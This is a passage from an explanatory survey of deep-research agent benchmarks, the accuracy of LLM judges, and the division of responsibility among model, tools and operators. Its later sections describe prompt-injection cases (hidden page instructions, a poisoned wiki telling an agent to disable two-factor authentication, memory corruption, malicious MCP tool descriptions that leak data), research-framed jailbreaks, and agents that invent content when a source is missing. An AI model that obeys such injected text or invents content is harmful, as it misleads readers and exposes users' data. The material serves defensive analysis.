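DREAM checks whether claims are true without using the report's citations. Its grader rewrites each claim as a neutral search query, to avoid favouring a particular result, and compares the claim with what the search returns. For the claim that the supplement lowers blood pressure by 15 mmHg, the query might be "effect of the supplement on blood pressure". In the test with false claims, the score from this check fell as the number of errors rose. However, the grader depends on its own search, and planted pages could mislead it as they mislead research agents.

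The method also covers claims without citations, which FACT leaves out. DEER covers them too, partly by working out which earlier sentences a claim depends on. Its set of sources for a sentence s is

V(s) = C(s) ∪ C(s₁) ∪ C(s₂) ∪ …,

where C(s) contains the citations in the sentence and s₁, s₂ and so on are the earlier sentences that it relies on. Suppose a report cites a trial for a fall of 5 mmHg and later remarks, without a citation, that the effect was modest. DEER can check that remark against the page cited for the trial. This is more selective than the rule used by Onweller and colleagues, which applied a citation to every uncited sentence before it in the passage.

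Checking the claims in a report does not reveal what it left out, such as trials of a supplement that found no change. Graders need a rubric or a reference report to find these omissions.

### What each benchmark covers

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, October 13, 2026) concentrates on such omissions. The benchmark starts from a Wikipedia article, such as the one on the Cunard Line, and follows links up to three steps away. Claude Opus 4.8 chose which links to keep, wrote the research questions and turned each link into a criterion that is met if the report covers the relationship between the two subjects. Each task has about 306 criteria, which the agents do not see.

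The benchmark scores breadth across ten main directions of research and depth along chains of related facts. The overall score for a task is √(breadth × depth), so a report with 80% breadth and 20% depth gets 40%, below the ordinary average of 50%. Wikipedia's links limit what counts as coverage, so a report that approaches the subject in another sensible way may lose points.

The five benchmarks compare as follows:

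| Benchmark | Built by | Who wrote the tasks | What the grader verifies | Uncited claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRACO | Perplexity | Perplexity users, with changes by a model | Facts and other criteria in the rubric | Checked only if a criterion covers them |
| LiveResearchBench | Salesforce and two universities | Experts | Coverage, consistency, depth, presentation and citations | Flagged as uncited, but not checked for truth |
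| DEER | LG AI Research and two universities | Experts, who adapted exam questions | Report quality and claims | Checked |
| DREAM | Amazon Web Services and Georgia Tech | Taken from other benchmarks | Writing, coverage, reasoning, claims and sources | Checked |
| DRBench Pro | Zhejiang University and Tencent | Claude Opus 4.8 | Coverage of relationships in Wikipedia | Count towards coverage, with no separate check |

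Length alone does not explain the ranking in DRBench Pro's October 2026 results. Claude Opus 5 with web search led with 57.0% overall coverage, and its reports averaged about 5,300 words. Grok 4.5 scored 51.0% with reports averaging about 1,700 words, and OpenAI's much older o3 Deep Research scored 49.5%. Perplexity Sonar Deep Research wrote almost 9,000 words per report and scored 46.1%.

A Claude model also built the tasks, which could favour another Claude model. To test this, Huang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark with Kimi K2.6 and compared four systems on ten tasks. Claude Opus 5 still came first, but its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. A lead of 2.6 points on only ten tasks could be due to chance.

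The top systems reported with the other benchmarks are older. Open Deep Research with GPT-5 had the highest average in LiveResearchBench in 2025, and GPT-5 with search had the highest in DEER. Neither these results nor DRACO's from February 2026 include GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5. Scores are not comparable across benchmarks, because a point may represent a listed fact, a mark from a judge or a link between two Wikipedia articles.

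### Why quality and citation rankings differ

DeepResearch Bench graded the same 2025 systems for both quality and citations:

| System | Quality score | Citation accuracy | Effective citations per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Deep Research with GPT-5 | 50.6 | 32.9% | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 49.7 | 78.3% | 165 |
| OpenAI deep research | 46.5 | 75.0% | 40 |
| Doubao Deep Research | 44.3 | 52.9% | 53 |
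| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 40.7 | 93.7% | 32 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 40.5 | 82.6% | 31 |

The system with the best quality score had the worst citation accuracy, and the two systems with the lowest quality scores had the most accurate citations. This is mainly because the two scores measure different things. The quality score rewards complete and insightful text, and a report can meet its criteria without a working link. FACT, which scores citations, gives no credit for good organisation or for an important fact without a citation.

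A report that covers more material also gives the system more chances to cite the wrong page. At the rates in the table, a Gemini report would have about 46 claim-citation pairs in which the cited page doesn't support the claim, and a Claude report would have about two, but the Gemini report would also have five times as many supported pairs.

LiveResearchBench found a similar trade-off between coverage and citation. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research scored 85.0 for coverage but only 30.9 for linking its factual claims to sources. Deerflow+, an open-source system that the researchers modified to improve its citations, scored 61.6 for coverage and 81.4 for linking claims to sources. Wang and colleagues suggest that systems with several agents lose material when they compress hundreds of pages to fit the model's input, but that the explicit citation steps in these systems keep claims attached to sources.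 This explanation fits the scores, but the systems differ in too many other ways for the comparison to confirm it.

A high score for attaching citations also doesn't mean that the citations are right. Open Deep Research did well at attaching them, scoring 77.2, but its market analysis reports averaged 91.9 citation errors. Of these, 68.4 were sources that did not support the claim, and the rest were dead or irrelevant links. (The paper's text describes all 91.9 as unsupported claims, but its table gives that number as the total.) GPT-5 with search scored lower for attaching citations, at 69.0, but averaged fewer errors on the same kind of task, at 65.0. These are counts, so a report with more citations can have more errors even if a smaller share of its citations is wrong.

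In DEER, GPT-5 with search had the highest overall average, 6.67 out of 10, but ranked seventh of the eight systems with web access on the reliability of its information. OpenAI's deep research system ranked first on that measure, with 7.14, but was weaker on analysis. The researchers also found that models often wrote better-structured and better-argued reports when they reasoned without search. They suggest that a large amount of outside material can blur the argument. A ranking based mainly on the quality of the text could therefore favour a system that did little research.

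Even factual accuracy and citation quality can point in opposite directions. DREAM combines the share of claims with a citation, A, and the share of those claims that the cited page supports, F, in one score:

citation integrity = 2AF ÷ (A + F).

If 3% of claims have a citation and 90% of those citations are good, the citation integrity score is only about 6%. Smolagents Open Deep Research, running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 4.8% because it rarely cited anything. It still had the highest scores of three open-source systems for factual accuracy (58.2%), writing and reasoning. LangChain's Open Deep Research had the highest citation integrity, at 15.9%, but the lowest factual accuracy, at 44.6%. A reader would get more accurate information from the Smolagents system but would have to find the evidence again to confirm it.

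The rankings do not always conflict. In DRACO, versions of Perplexity's system came first in all four categories. But the same judge graded every category from the same rubric, and the citation criteria did not test whether sources supported the claims in the way FACT does. Among the lower-ranked systems, Gemini Deep Research scored 87.1% for presentation and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.8%, while Claude scored higher than Gemini on factual accuracy and citations. Their overall scores were almost the same, at 59.0% and 59.8%, so someone choosing between them would need the category scores to see these differences.

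## How accurate the graders are

Benchmarks for long reports rely on LLM judges, so a judge's mistakes carry over into the scores. Researchers test judges in two main ways. One is to insert a known fault into a report, or into the record of an agent's steps, and see whether the judge gives it a lower score. The tester knows the right answer, but the fault may not resemble the mistakes that agents really make. The other is to compare the judge's verdicts with human labels for the same reports. These labels cover real mistakes, though they can also be wrong.

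### Planted faults

*Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as judges on REFLECT, a benchmark released in May 2026. The benchmark has 472 pairs of texts, each consisting of an original and a copy that a language model edited in one place to add a fault. Two annotators checked that the fault was in the copy and not in the original. Any other faults in the original are also in the copy.

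The 17 types of fault fall into three groups:

| Where the fault is | Pairs | Types | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning steps | 140 | 4 | Repeats a search without progress; invents a finding |
| Tool use | 132 | 6 | Searches for the wrong name or date; credits a claim to the wrong source |
| Final report | 200 | 7 | Omits part of the answer; drifts off topic; contradicts itself |

In the main test, the judge scored each text separately on several criteria, without seeing the two versions side by side. It passed only if it gave the original a strictly higher average score. The results for six of the judges were:

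| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |

No judge scored 55% or higher in any group. With 200 pairs, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about seven points, so the ranking of the top judges means little.

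The chance level depends on ties, because a tie counts as a failure. If a judge gave random scores that tied with probability t, its expected accuracy would be (1 − t)/2. That is 50% if it never tied and 40% if it picked one of five scores at random. A judge that always gave both versions the same score would get 0%, and Qwen3-32B probably did this with the reasoning faults.

The best judges therefore scored about as well as a coin toss, but they weren't necessarily guessing, because ties count as failures. GPT-5.3-Codex scored the better version higher in 95 of the 200 report pairs, and the accuracy figures alone don't show how many of the other 105 were ties. If 80 were, it was right in 95 of the 120 pairs where its scores differed, or 79%. If none were, it preferred the faulty version in more than half of the pairs.

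Some of the faults are also very small. In one copy, the only change is from "admits" to "admit", so a sensible person might give both reports the same overall score. A more serious edit changes "selenate" to "selenite" in a sentence about fertiliser, which makes the claim false. Another swaps two citation numbers, which a judge could hardly detect without checking the sources.

Judges did better when they scored a single passage or step instead of the whole text. On report faults, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 38.0% to 55.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 32.5% to 56.9%, both slightly above the 55% limit in the paper's abstract. Much of the problem is therefore that one local error barely changes the overall score. But a judge that sees only one passage may miss a report's gradual drift from the question. Using separate criteria also helped, as Gemini's accuracy on passages was only 23.2% without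 them.

Developers also use judges to pick the best of several drafts. Judges were less accurate when they had to pick the original from a group that also held four to seven faulty copies. Some of that drop is expected, because a random pick would be right only 12.5–20% of the time.

### One criterion at a time

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, June 2026) tests judges on an easier task. Each item in its benchmark, RuVerBench, contains one criterion and one text, and the judge decides whether the text meets the criterion, without having to work out what might be wrong. Of the 2,458 items, 1,615 concern research reports and the rest concern coding agents. Two groups of people independently labelled every item, and the researchers then settled the disagreements.

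The score is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of met criteria that the judge passes + share of unmet criteria that it fails).

Balanced accuracy prevents a judge from scoring well by always giving the more common answer. The research reports failed 984 of the 1,615 criteria, so a judge that marked every criterion as failed would be right 61% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

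On research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest balanced accuracy of 18 models, at 94.7%. Kimi K2.6 scored 92.2%, Claude Opus 4.7 91.7% and GPT-5.4 91.4%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 51.6%, close to chance. The two human groups scored 95.4% and 93.6%, so the best model did about as well as the people. This comparison favours the people somewhat, because any mistake both groups made was counted as the correct answer.

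The researchers removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, so the high scores apply to well-written ones. The judge also has to decide only whether the report contains a particular claim, not whether the claim is true. For example, if a criterion requires the report to give the average fall in blood pressure as 5 mmHg, whoever wrote the criterion has already established the right figure.

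Judges commonly made two kinds of error. Some accepted a partial match, such as a table row that lacked required details. Others added requirements of their own. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described the right software filter because the answer did not call the filter a necessary safeguard.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored similarly but mostly made different mistakes. On research reports, their errors overlapped by an average of 16.1%. A second judge from another company might catch many of the first one's mistakes, though Peng and colleagues tested only repeated votes by the same model.

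#### Prompt wording, batching and voting

The researchers tested three common adjustments with six judges on a fifth of the items, or about 320 criteria for research reports. The table shows the range of changes in balanced accuracy across the six judges.

| Adjustment | Change on research reports, in points |
|---|---|
| Wording that accepts equivalent phrasing | −2.5 to +2.4 |
| Wording that demands explicit and complete coverage | −4.0 to +1.0 |
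| Two criteria in one call | −3.7 to +1.8 |
| Three criteria in one call | −6.5 to +2.3 |
| Four criteria in one call | −1.9 to +0.8 |
| Majority of five votes | −0.1 to +1.1 |

Grading several criteria in one call saves money, but five of the six judges lost between 2.6 and 6.5 points of accuracy with three criteria. Oddly, four criteria did less harm than three, so differences of a few points may be noise. The loss of accuracy was much clearer for coding agents, whose records are about seven times as long as the research reports. With four or five criteria per call, every judge became less accurate, often by more than ten points.

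Voting helps only when a judge is usually right about the item in question. If a judge gives the right answer with probability p in each independent vote, the chance that a majority of three is right is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If a grader has an 80% chance of judging an item correctly and its votes are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time with three votes and 94% with five. If the chance is only 40%, the majority is right 35% of the time with three votes and 32% with five. Repeated voting therefore makes errors more likely on items the grader usually gets wrong. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, lost 3.6 points on the coding items when it voted nine times.

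### Agreement with a judge's explanation

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) obtained a much more favourable result in *A Tale of Two Graphs*. To validate the LLM judge used to evaluate their own deep research system, they chose five reports from that system and five from OpenAI's. The judge made 254 decisions on individual criteria across the ten reports, and five annotators unanimously endorsed 225 of them (88.6%).

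This is compatible with the low scores on REFLECT, because it is easier to accept a stated reason than to find a hidden fault. Annotators saw the judge's analysis and scores for each report. If the judge overlooked an invented figure, an annotator would have to find the error without help from the analysis.

The two studies also count errors differently. Shi and colleagues had about 25 decisions per report. If a judge missed one serious fault in every report, and each fault made one decision wrong, the other 24 would still be right, and annotators could properly endorse 96% of all the decisions. On REFLECT, a judge that missed every fault would score 0%.

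High agreement can also arise by chance. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

In RuVerBench, the two human groups agreed on 90.4% of items. Met and unmet criteria were about equally common overall, so chance agreement would be about 50%, which gives a kappa of 0.81. If two annotators each endorsed 95% of a judge's decisions at random, they would agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), but kappa would be zero. A high rate of endorsement is therefore weak evidence that the judge is accurate unless the annotators also reject its bad decisions. Testers could check this by reversing some of the judge's decisions and seeing whether the annotators notice.

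The match can be lower when people label the items themselves. For example, Hirsch and colleagues reported 76% for a harder labelling task.

### When the human labels are wrong

These comparisons treat human labels as correct. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues tested that assumption in *DeepFact* (March 2026). They recruited PhD students who had published in the fields they would check, such as public health and control theory. Each student proposed research questions, chose three of the resulting AI reports and judged whether selected claims were true by checking them against the wider literature, not just the cited pages.

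The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the rest. They had made 120 of these false by adding a realistic error, such as a reversed cause and effect. The other 23 were narrow claims they had confirmed against a source. The experts knew about the hidden tests and had to pass them to receive full pay.

Working alone, the experts judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Of the 143 claims, 120 were false, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The experts accepted at least 33 of the false claims, even if they also misjudged all 23 true ones. The 60.8% doesn't show how often experts err on ordinary claims, most of which are true. The study was also small, since 15 reports at three per expert implies only five experts. Still, it shows that specialists can miss many errors when they check a long report, where a single difficult claim can take hours to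 settle.

Adding a second annotator may not make the labels more accurate. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues found that annotators from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the main annotator, which raised agreement but not accuracy.

#### Labels that can change

Huang and colleagues therefore developed a method called Audit-then-Score. The benchmark stores a label for each claim and the reasons for that label. When an AI fact-checker disagrees with a label, it has to submit its own verdict and evidence. An auditor compares the two arguments and changes the label if the fact-checker's is stronger. The fact-checker receives a score only after this step.

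The same experts audited three fact-checkers in turn, each stronger than the last. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3% and finally 90.9%. The paper's breakdown of how experts responded to a fact-checker matches the first of these rounds:

| Expert's first answer | Fact-checker's answer | Expert's final answer | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
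| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |

The experts corrected 32 of their own mistakes after seeing the fact-checker's verdicts and were misled four times. Their resulting accuracy of 80.4% was higher than the fact-checker's own, about 73%, so they did not simply accept its verdicts.

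Looking at a claim twice could have helped by itself, but in the 16 cases where the fact-checker was also wrong, no expert found the right answer. Those cases also show the method's main limit, which is that an error stays when the label and the fact-checker agree on a wrong answer, because there is no dispute to audit.

Some apparent mistakes by judges are really mistakes in the labels. The researchers' own fact-checker, DeepFact-Eval, agreed with 84.6% of the labels in SciFact, an older benchmark of scientific claims. After reviewing the disagreements, the researchers raised its estimated accuracy to 94.7%. However, reviewing just the disagreements can only raise the score, because it leaves out cases where the label and the fact-checker are both wrong.

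DeepFact-Eval, running on GPT-4.1, also scored 83.4% on the new benchmark, while no rival exceeded 69.1%. But it had helped revise that benchmark's labels, which may have given it an advantage. Huang and colleagues recognise that revisions can fit a benchmark to the behaviour of the systems that challenge its labels, and they plan another expert review whenever more than 5% of the labels have changed.

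### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

If testers know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct its scores. Let s be the true share of claims that the cited pages support. The judge passes a share a of the supported claims and a share b of the unsupported ones, so it reports

r = a × s + b × (1 − s).

Solving for s gives the correction:

s = (r − b) ÷ (a − b).

In the report on the supplement, the cited pages support 20 of the 40 claims. Suppose that a judge passes 90% of supported claims and 30% of unsupported ones. It passes 18 of the 20 supported claims and six of the 20 unsupported ones, for a total of 24, and reports 60% support. The correction recovers the true figure:

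s = (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50.

The formula corrects the total but does not identify the misjudged claims, so the 24 passed claims a reader relied on would include six that lack support.

To estimate a and b, people have to label a sample of claims, and any errors in their labels affect the correction. A small sample also makes the correction less precise. If the 30% came from 100 unsupported claims, it would have a margin of error of about nine points. The corrected figure could then be anywhere from 41% to 57%, even if the other numbers were exact.

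A more accurate judge's results need less correction. The best balanced accuracy on RuVerBench is 94.7%. A judge with that accuracy could pass 94.7% of supported claims and 5.3% of unsupported ones. The measured share of supported claims would then be 23% when the true share was 20%, and 86% when it was 90%. But a judge this good at checking criteria may be worse at checking citations.

#### When errors reverse a ranking

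If a judge makes the same kinds of error at the same rates on two systems, the better system will still tend to come first. The judge's errors only shrink the gap between them, by a factor of a − b. If the error rates differ between the systems, the order can change:

| | True support | Supported claims passed | Unsupported claims passed | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50% | 90% | 30% | 60% |
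| System B, same error rates | 60% | 90% | 30% | 66% |
| System B, different error rates | 60% | 80% | 10% | 52% |

If the error rates are the same for both systems, system B's true lead of ten points shrinks to six, which chance could more easily reverse on a small test. With the different rates, system B falls eight points behind even though its citations are better. This could happen if system A usually cites a page on the right topic, which a lenient judge accepts, while system B often needs two pages to support one sentence, which a strict judge rejects.

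Correcting system B's score with system A's error rates would make the score less accurate, giving (0.52 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60, or 37%. Testers therefore need a labelled sample from each system they compare.

#### Judges from the same model family

A judge might favour reports written by the same model or by others from the same company. Higher scores alone wouldn't prove bias, because those reports might be better. A fair test would check the judge's verdicts against human labels to see whether it passes unsupported claims from its own model family more often than those from other families. Even a modest bias could matter. If the judge in the example passed 40% of unsupported claims from its own family instead of 30%, a report with half its claims supported would score 65% instead of 60%.

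RuVerBench did not test whether judges favour their own model family, so it provides only indirect evidence. Peng and colleagues ranked the 18 judges once on research reports that came with the original benchmarks and again on reports that the researchers generated with other models. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean the same order, so which judge looks best depends somewhat on who wrote the reports.

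Testers can reduce the risk by using judges from companies whose models are not in the comparison, or by checking whether the ranking stays the same with a different judge. In DRACO, the same Claude-based system came first with both a Gemini judge and a GPT judge.

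## How responsibility is divided among model, tools and application

Five parties may have had a part in a false figure in a finished report. Someone published it, a search company ranked the page, and a model developer trained the model to weigh evidence. The application operator decided what the agent could search and how to present the result, and the user relied on it. One company can have several of these roles, as OpenAI does by both developing the model and operating ChatGPT. In contrast, the Perplexity system that led the DRACO benchmark ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The same model did worse on DRACO with only ordinary search and code tools, so an operator can change the quality of a report without changing the model.

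### Where trust passes from one party to another

Luo and colleagues identify five trust boundaries, points where one party relies on something that another party controls. The table lists each boundary with an example of a failure there. The last three columns are inferences from what each party can see and change.

| Boundary | Example of a failure | Who can see it | Who can prevent it | Who bears the loss |
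|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to agent | The agent misreads the question, or the user disguises a harmful request | The user, if the product shows a plan; the operator, from its logs | The operator and the model developer | The user, or the people whom the request would harm |
| Agent to web pages | A seller's page gives a false figure | The seller; anyone who compares it with good sources | The operator, by limiting sites; the developer, by training the model to weigh sources | The reader and honest competitors |
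| Agent to search service | The service inserts a page into the results, or records private details from queries | The search service; sometimes the operator | The search service; the operator, by choosing the supplier and limiting what queries contain | The reader, or the owner of the private data |
| Reading to planning | One page's invented criterion steers the later searches | The operator, from the record of the run | The operator and the developer | The reader |
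| Report to reader | A cited page does not support the claim | Anyone who opens the page | The operator, by checking before delivery; the reader, by checking afterwards | The reader, and anyone whom the report misdescribes |

The operator can see most of these failures but seldom bears the loss they cause. This mismatch is greatest at the boundary between reading and planning, because someone who has only the finished report cannot tell which page suggested which search. Researchers have also studied this boundary least. Only nine of the 34 security studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed involve the planning stage.

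In systems with several agents, the same boundary covers the work agents pass to each other and any memory they share. Chu describes how a document from a routine search could corrupt an agent's long-term memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later, with nothing unusual to detect at either time. The person who receives the bad report would have no reason to check the earlier search.

At the boundary between user and agent, the user may be the attacker. In one experiment that Luo and colleagues cite, requests that a model would refuse on their own produced harmful reports when someone presented them as academic research or inserted a research plan. Those reports were better structured and easier to act on than ordinary chat answers. Such attacks harm people who never used the product.

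One kind of failure does cost the operator money. An attacker can lure an agent into endless searching, which runs up the bill for computing and search services. *Agent-Fence*, another study in the review, ranked this among the highest risks for the eight kinds of agent it tested. An operator that charges a flat subscription would pay for the wasted searches, which gives it a more direct reason to limit them than to prevent a false claim that the user may never discover.

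### What developers tell their models about retrieved text

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document on how their models should behave. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), every instruction has a level of authority. The highest level, called root, contains rules that nobody can override in a conversation. The lower levels are, in order, system messages, developers (the companies that build applications, called operators here), users, and guidelines that apply by default. Text from tools, quoted text and attached files have no authority, so the model should treat any instructions in them as information.

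However, a user can give some authority to a tool's output even without saying so. Someone who asks a coding agent to add a feature probably wants it to follow the project's instruction file. OpenAI clarified this in October 2025 and tells the model to use judgement. The model should ignore instructions unrelated to the task and follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk. If an instruction might be intended but could do serious harm, the model should ask. Otherwise it should make its best guess and state its assumption prominently in the answer. It should also trust an instruction file in the project directory more than a stray download, and "a random web page should not be trusted at all".

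In an OpenAI example that combines these rules, a user asks the agent to follow the security procedures on the company's internal wiki, but an attacker has added an instruction to the page to switch off two-factor authentication. Although the user delegated authority to the page, the model should still stop and ask, because the instruction contradicts normal security practice.

OpenAI revises the document often, but its *Model Release Notes* list no change to the rules on tool output in the December 2025 and August 2026 revisions. The August revision clarified how a model should handle a false or unsupported premise, and added a section on being clear about the model's capabilities and limits. The guidance on premises is relevant to the leading questions in DeepTRACE, which often drew one-sided answers.

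Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, reaches a similar rule by simpler means. Claude takes instructions from three principals: Anthropic, the operator and the user. Search results, documents and other tool output are not principals, so Claude should treat any instructions in them as information. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good judgement to giving the model strict rules, but it says rules make more sense where errors would be very serious, where judgement may not be robust, or where the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate the model. Hidden instructions on web pages arguably meet all three conditions when the agent reading them can also send private data.

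#### Refusing an instruction and doubting a fact

Suppose the supplement seller writes on its page that AI readers should leave out unfavourable trials, and also claims a fall of 15 mmHg. The model can refuse the instruction simply because it came from a web page, since an agent can do its job without following any instructions from the web. It can't dismiss the figure for the same reason, because nearly every fact in the report comes from a web page. It has to compare the figure with the trials, consider who published it and judge whether the sources are independent.

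The two judgements are connected because a hidden instruction is evidence about how far the publisher can be trusted. A person who found that the seller had tried to manipulate AI readers would probably distrust the 15 mmHg figure too. A model that ignores the instruction but keeps the figure has resisted the injection without taking that evidence into account.

Both companies give looser guidance on reliability than on authority. OpenAI tells its models to use reliable sources for factual questions and to give each view attention in proportion to the evidence for it. Anthropic tells Claude to be sceptical of content from low-quality websites, but lets it trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault. Anthropic also allows for separate guidelines on how to weigh search results of differing reliability. This guidance does not include a procedure for resolving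 conflicts between sources, such as when one trial contradicts five reviews that agree.

The rules also differ in how easily an operator can change them. In the October 2025 Model Spec, the rule against obeying untrusted text is at root level, so no operator can remove it. The default of an objective point of view, which includes the guidance on reliable sources, is at user level, so operators and users can override it. The advice to express uncertainty is a guideline, which an operator can override even by implication. OpenAI gives the example of an operator that tells the model to argue against affirmative action, and acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. A supplement seller could give a research assistant a similar one-sided instruction. OpenAI's usage policies forbid some kinds of deception, but the company, not the model, is responsible for enforcing them.

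The guideline on uncertainty ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. If we apply this ranking to each claim in a report, an agent should leave a gap when it cannot open a source. Zhang and colleagues at Oppo found that agents often filled such gaps with invented content.

Commercial pressure may discourage hedging. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant, a model for everyday chat, in March 2026, it promoted the update partly by promising fewer unnecessary caveats. It also promised fewer overly declarative phrases, so it was not simply trying to make the model sound more certain. But some readers may need a caveat that most find annoying.

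Both documents describe intended behaviour, and Anthropic says that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. Even a model that followed them perfectly would have to judge sources from the text the application gave it. According to Luo and colleagues, most existing systems leave that judgement to the model's implicit sense of authority, consistency and timeliness.

### What tools and operators can do that a model cannot

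The program that fetches a page has information that the model usually lacks, including whether the server returned an error, where a redirect led, when the page arrived and which parts a browser would have hidden. If the program passes on only plain text, both the model and the reader have to work without this information.

#### Recording where each claim came from

An operator can give every fetched page an identifier and keep a dated copy. The agent's notes can then include the identifiers of the pages they draw on, and the application can require them again in the report. This would help with several of the failures described in earlier sections. In AI-Q, for example, the orchestrator often dropped the researcher's citations, and ordinary software could have returned any uncited sentence to the orchestrator before the user saw it. A saved copy would also show what the page contained when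 the agent read it, even if the publisher later changed the page. Copyright and storage costs may limit how much of the copy an operator can show.

The same record makes most hallucinated URLs easy to stop. An address the agent invented will not be in the list of pages it fetched, so a program can reject any citation missing from that list. In the report on the supplement, this check would remove the three invented addresses among the 50 links without using a language model or visiting the web. It would also reject any real pages the model cited from memory, but the agent could fetch those and cite them again. The hallucinated URLs that Rao and colleagues found suggest that some operators did not apply such a check strictly, or applied it to search results that already contained dead addresses.

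Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder because it needs a judge, and judges make mistakes. An operator can still run a judge before delivering the report and mark the doubtful claims. Provenance records can also show that several sources go back to one site, although tagging alone stopped only some of the agenda-seeding attacks.

#### Limiting sites, data and actions

An operator can restrict searches to chosen sites. A hospital, for example, might limit a medical research agent to journals, trial registries and regulators. Like blocking forums, this excludes some honest sources, and a regulator's warning may appear in a newspaper first. The operator has to know what the product is for to choose the sites, so there is no obvious list for a general assistant.

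Separating private files from web access and checking links before the agent opens them can limit leaks, as described earlier. TechRepublic recommends that application code check every tool call against what the authenticated user may do. It also recommends human approval for payments, data exports, changes to access and destructive actions, with a log of each decision. A model can ask for approval, but only the surrounding software can block an action until it is approved.

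OpenAI proposes a similar division in the Model Spec. The user and the agent agree on a scope, which the application records in fields such as the permitted tools, the latest finishing time and the maximum cost. Any other agent that takes on the work must keep to the same limits. The scope also needs a time limit, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. OpenAI warns against asking for approval too often, because users may start accepting everything out of habit.

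ChatGPT Wallet, introduced in OpenAI's release notes for November 13, 2026, is an example of a strong control. It lets an agent buy things for the user. Before each purchase, the user sees the seller, the items, the total and the card, and authorises the payment with a fingerprint or face scan. The agent receives a substitute payment credential and never has the real card number, so it could not reveal that number even if it obeyed a malicious page.

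Research has no single decision equivalent to a purchase, because a report involves dozens of claims and hundreds of choices about what to read. The closest equivalent is approving the research plan. GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, can show its plan, as Google's product does, and the user can adjust it while the model works. This helps if the model has misread the question, but not if the agent picks up a criterion from a page an hour later, unless the product also shows changes to the plan.

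#### Settings that users cannot see

Operators also choose how much work the model does. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent reasoning at two of its settings, because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. The change also accidentally lowered the Extended setting, which OpenAI restored on February 4. Until then, people who had chosen longer reasoning got less of it under the same model name. OpenAI did not report any effect on accuracy, so it is unclear whether answers got worse. Still, the incident shows that a benchmark result for a named model may not describe the product a user has on a given day, and that only the operator is in a position to notice the difference.

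### Connectors and the supply of tools

A connector links an agent to an outside service, such as a mailbox, a company database or a specialist search engine. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. The service's provider runs an MCP server, which gives the application a list of tools and their descriptions. The model uses the descriptions to select which tool to call.

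A tool's description can also contain hidden instructions, and the model reads it before opening any page. Chu describes a malicious server that the agent cannot tell from a legitimate one and that extracts private data through instructions in its tool descriptions. The risk may be greater than with a web page, because an application often places tool descriptions next to its own instructions. The server can also change a description after the operator has approved it.

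The June 2025 version of the MCP specification gives responsibility mainly to the application. It warns that calling a tool can amount to running arbitrary code, and that applications should not trust descriptions of a tool's behaviour unless they come from a trusted server. Applications must also get the user's explicit consent before calling a tool. But the specification acknowledges that the protocol itself can't enforce these principles, so an application can follow the message format without ever asking for consent.

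Consent also offers little protection if the user cannot judge the server. Someone who connects a "medical literature" tool sees its name and perhaps the permissions it requests, but not how it selects papers. Without any hidden instruction, the server could bias a report by quietly leaving out trials that found no effect. The papers it returned could all be real, with working links, and every citation could support its claim. The operator could test the tool with searches for which it already knows the right results, or compare it with a second supplier. An individual user could do the same for one question, but would lose much of the time the agent had saved.

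Luo and colleagues rank an attacker who controls such suppliers as the strongest kind, but none of the studies they reviewed tested such an attacker. Research on MCP security has grown, and Chu counts seven peer-reviewed papers on it, but these concern agents in general and do not measure the effect on research reports.

Chu also offers a formal reason why one party's controls cannot replace another's. The survey divides an agent system into seven layers, from the model itself to memory, tools, cooperation between agents, outside suppliers and governance. According to its central theorem, a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. For example, a model trained to refuse hidden instructions will not detect that a search service has removed half the trials, because the text it receives contains no instruction. The theorem does not cover attacks that cross layers. An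 injection that arrives in a page, redirects the model and ends in an email passes through several layers, and a control at any of them may stop it. The theorem therefore supports a narrower practical lesson than it first suggests, which is that an operator cannot make up for an unvetted supplier by choosing a better model.

### Terms of use and legal liability

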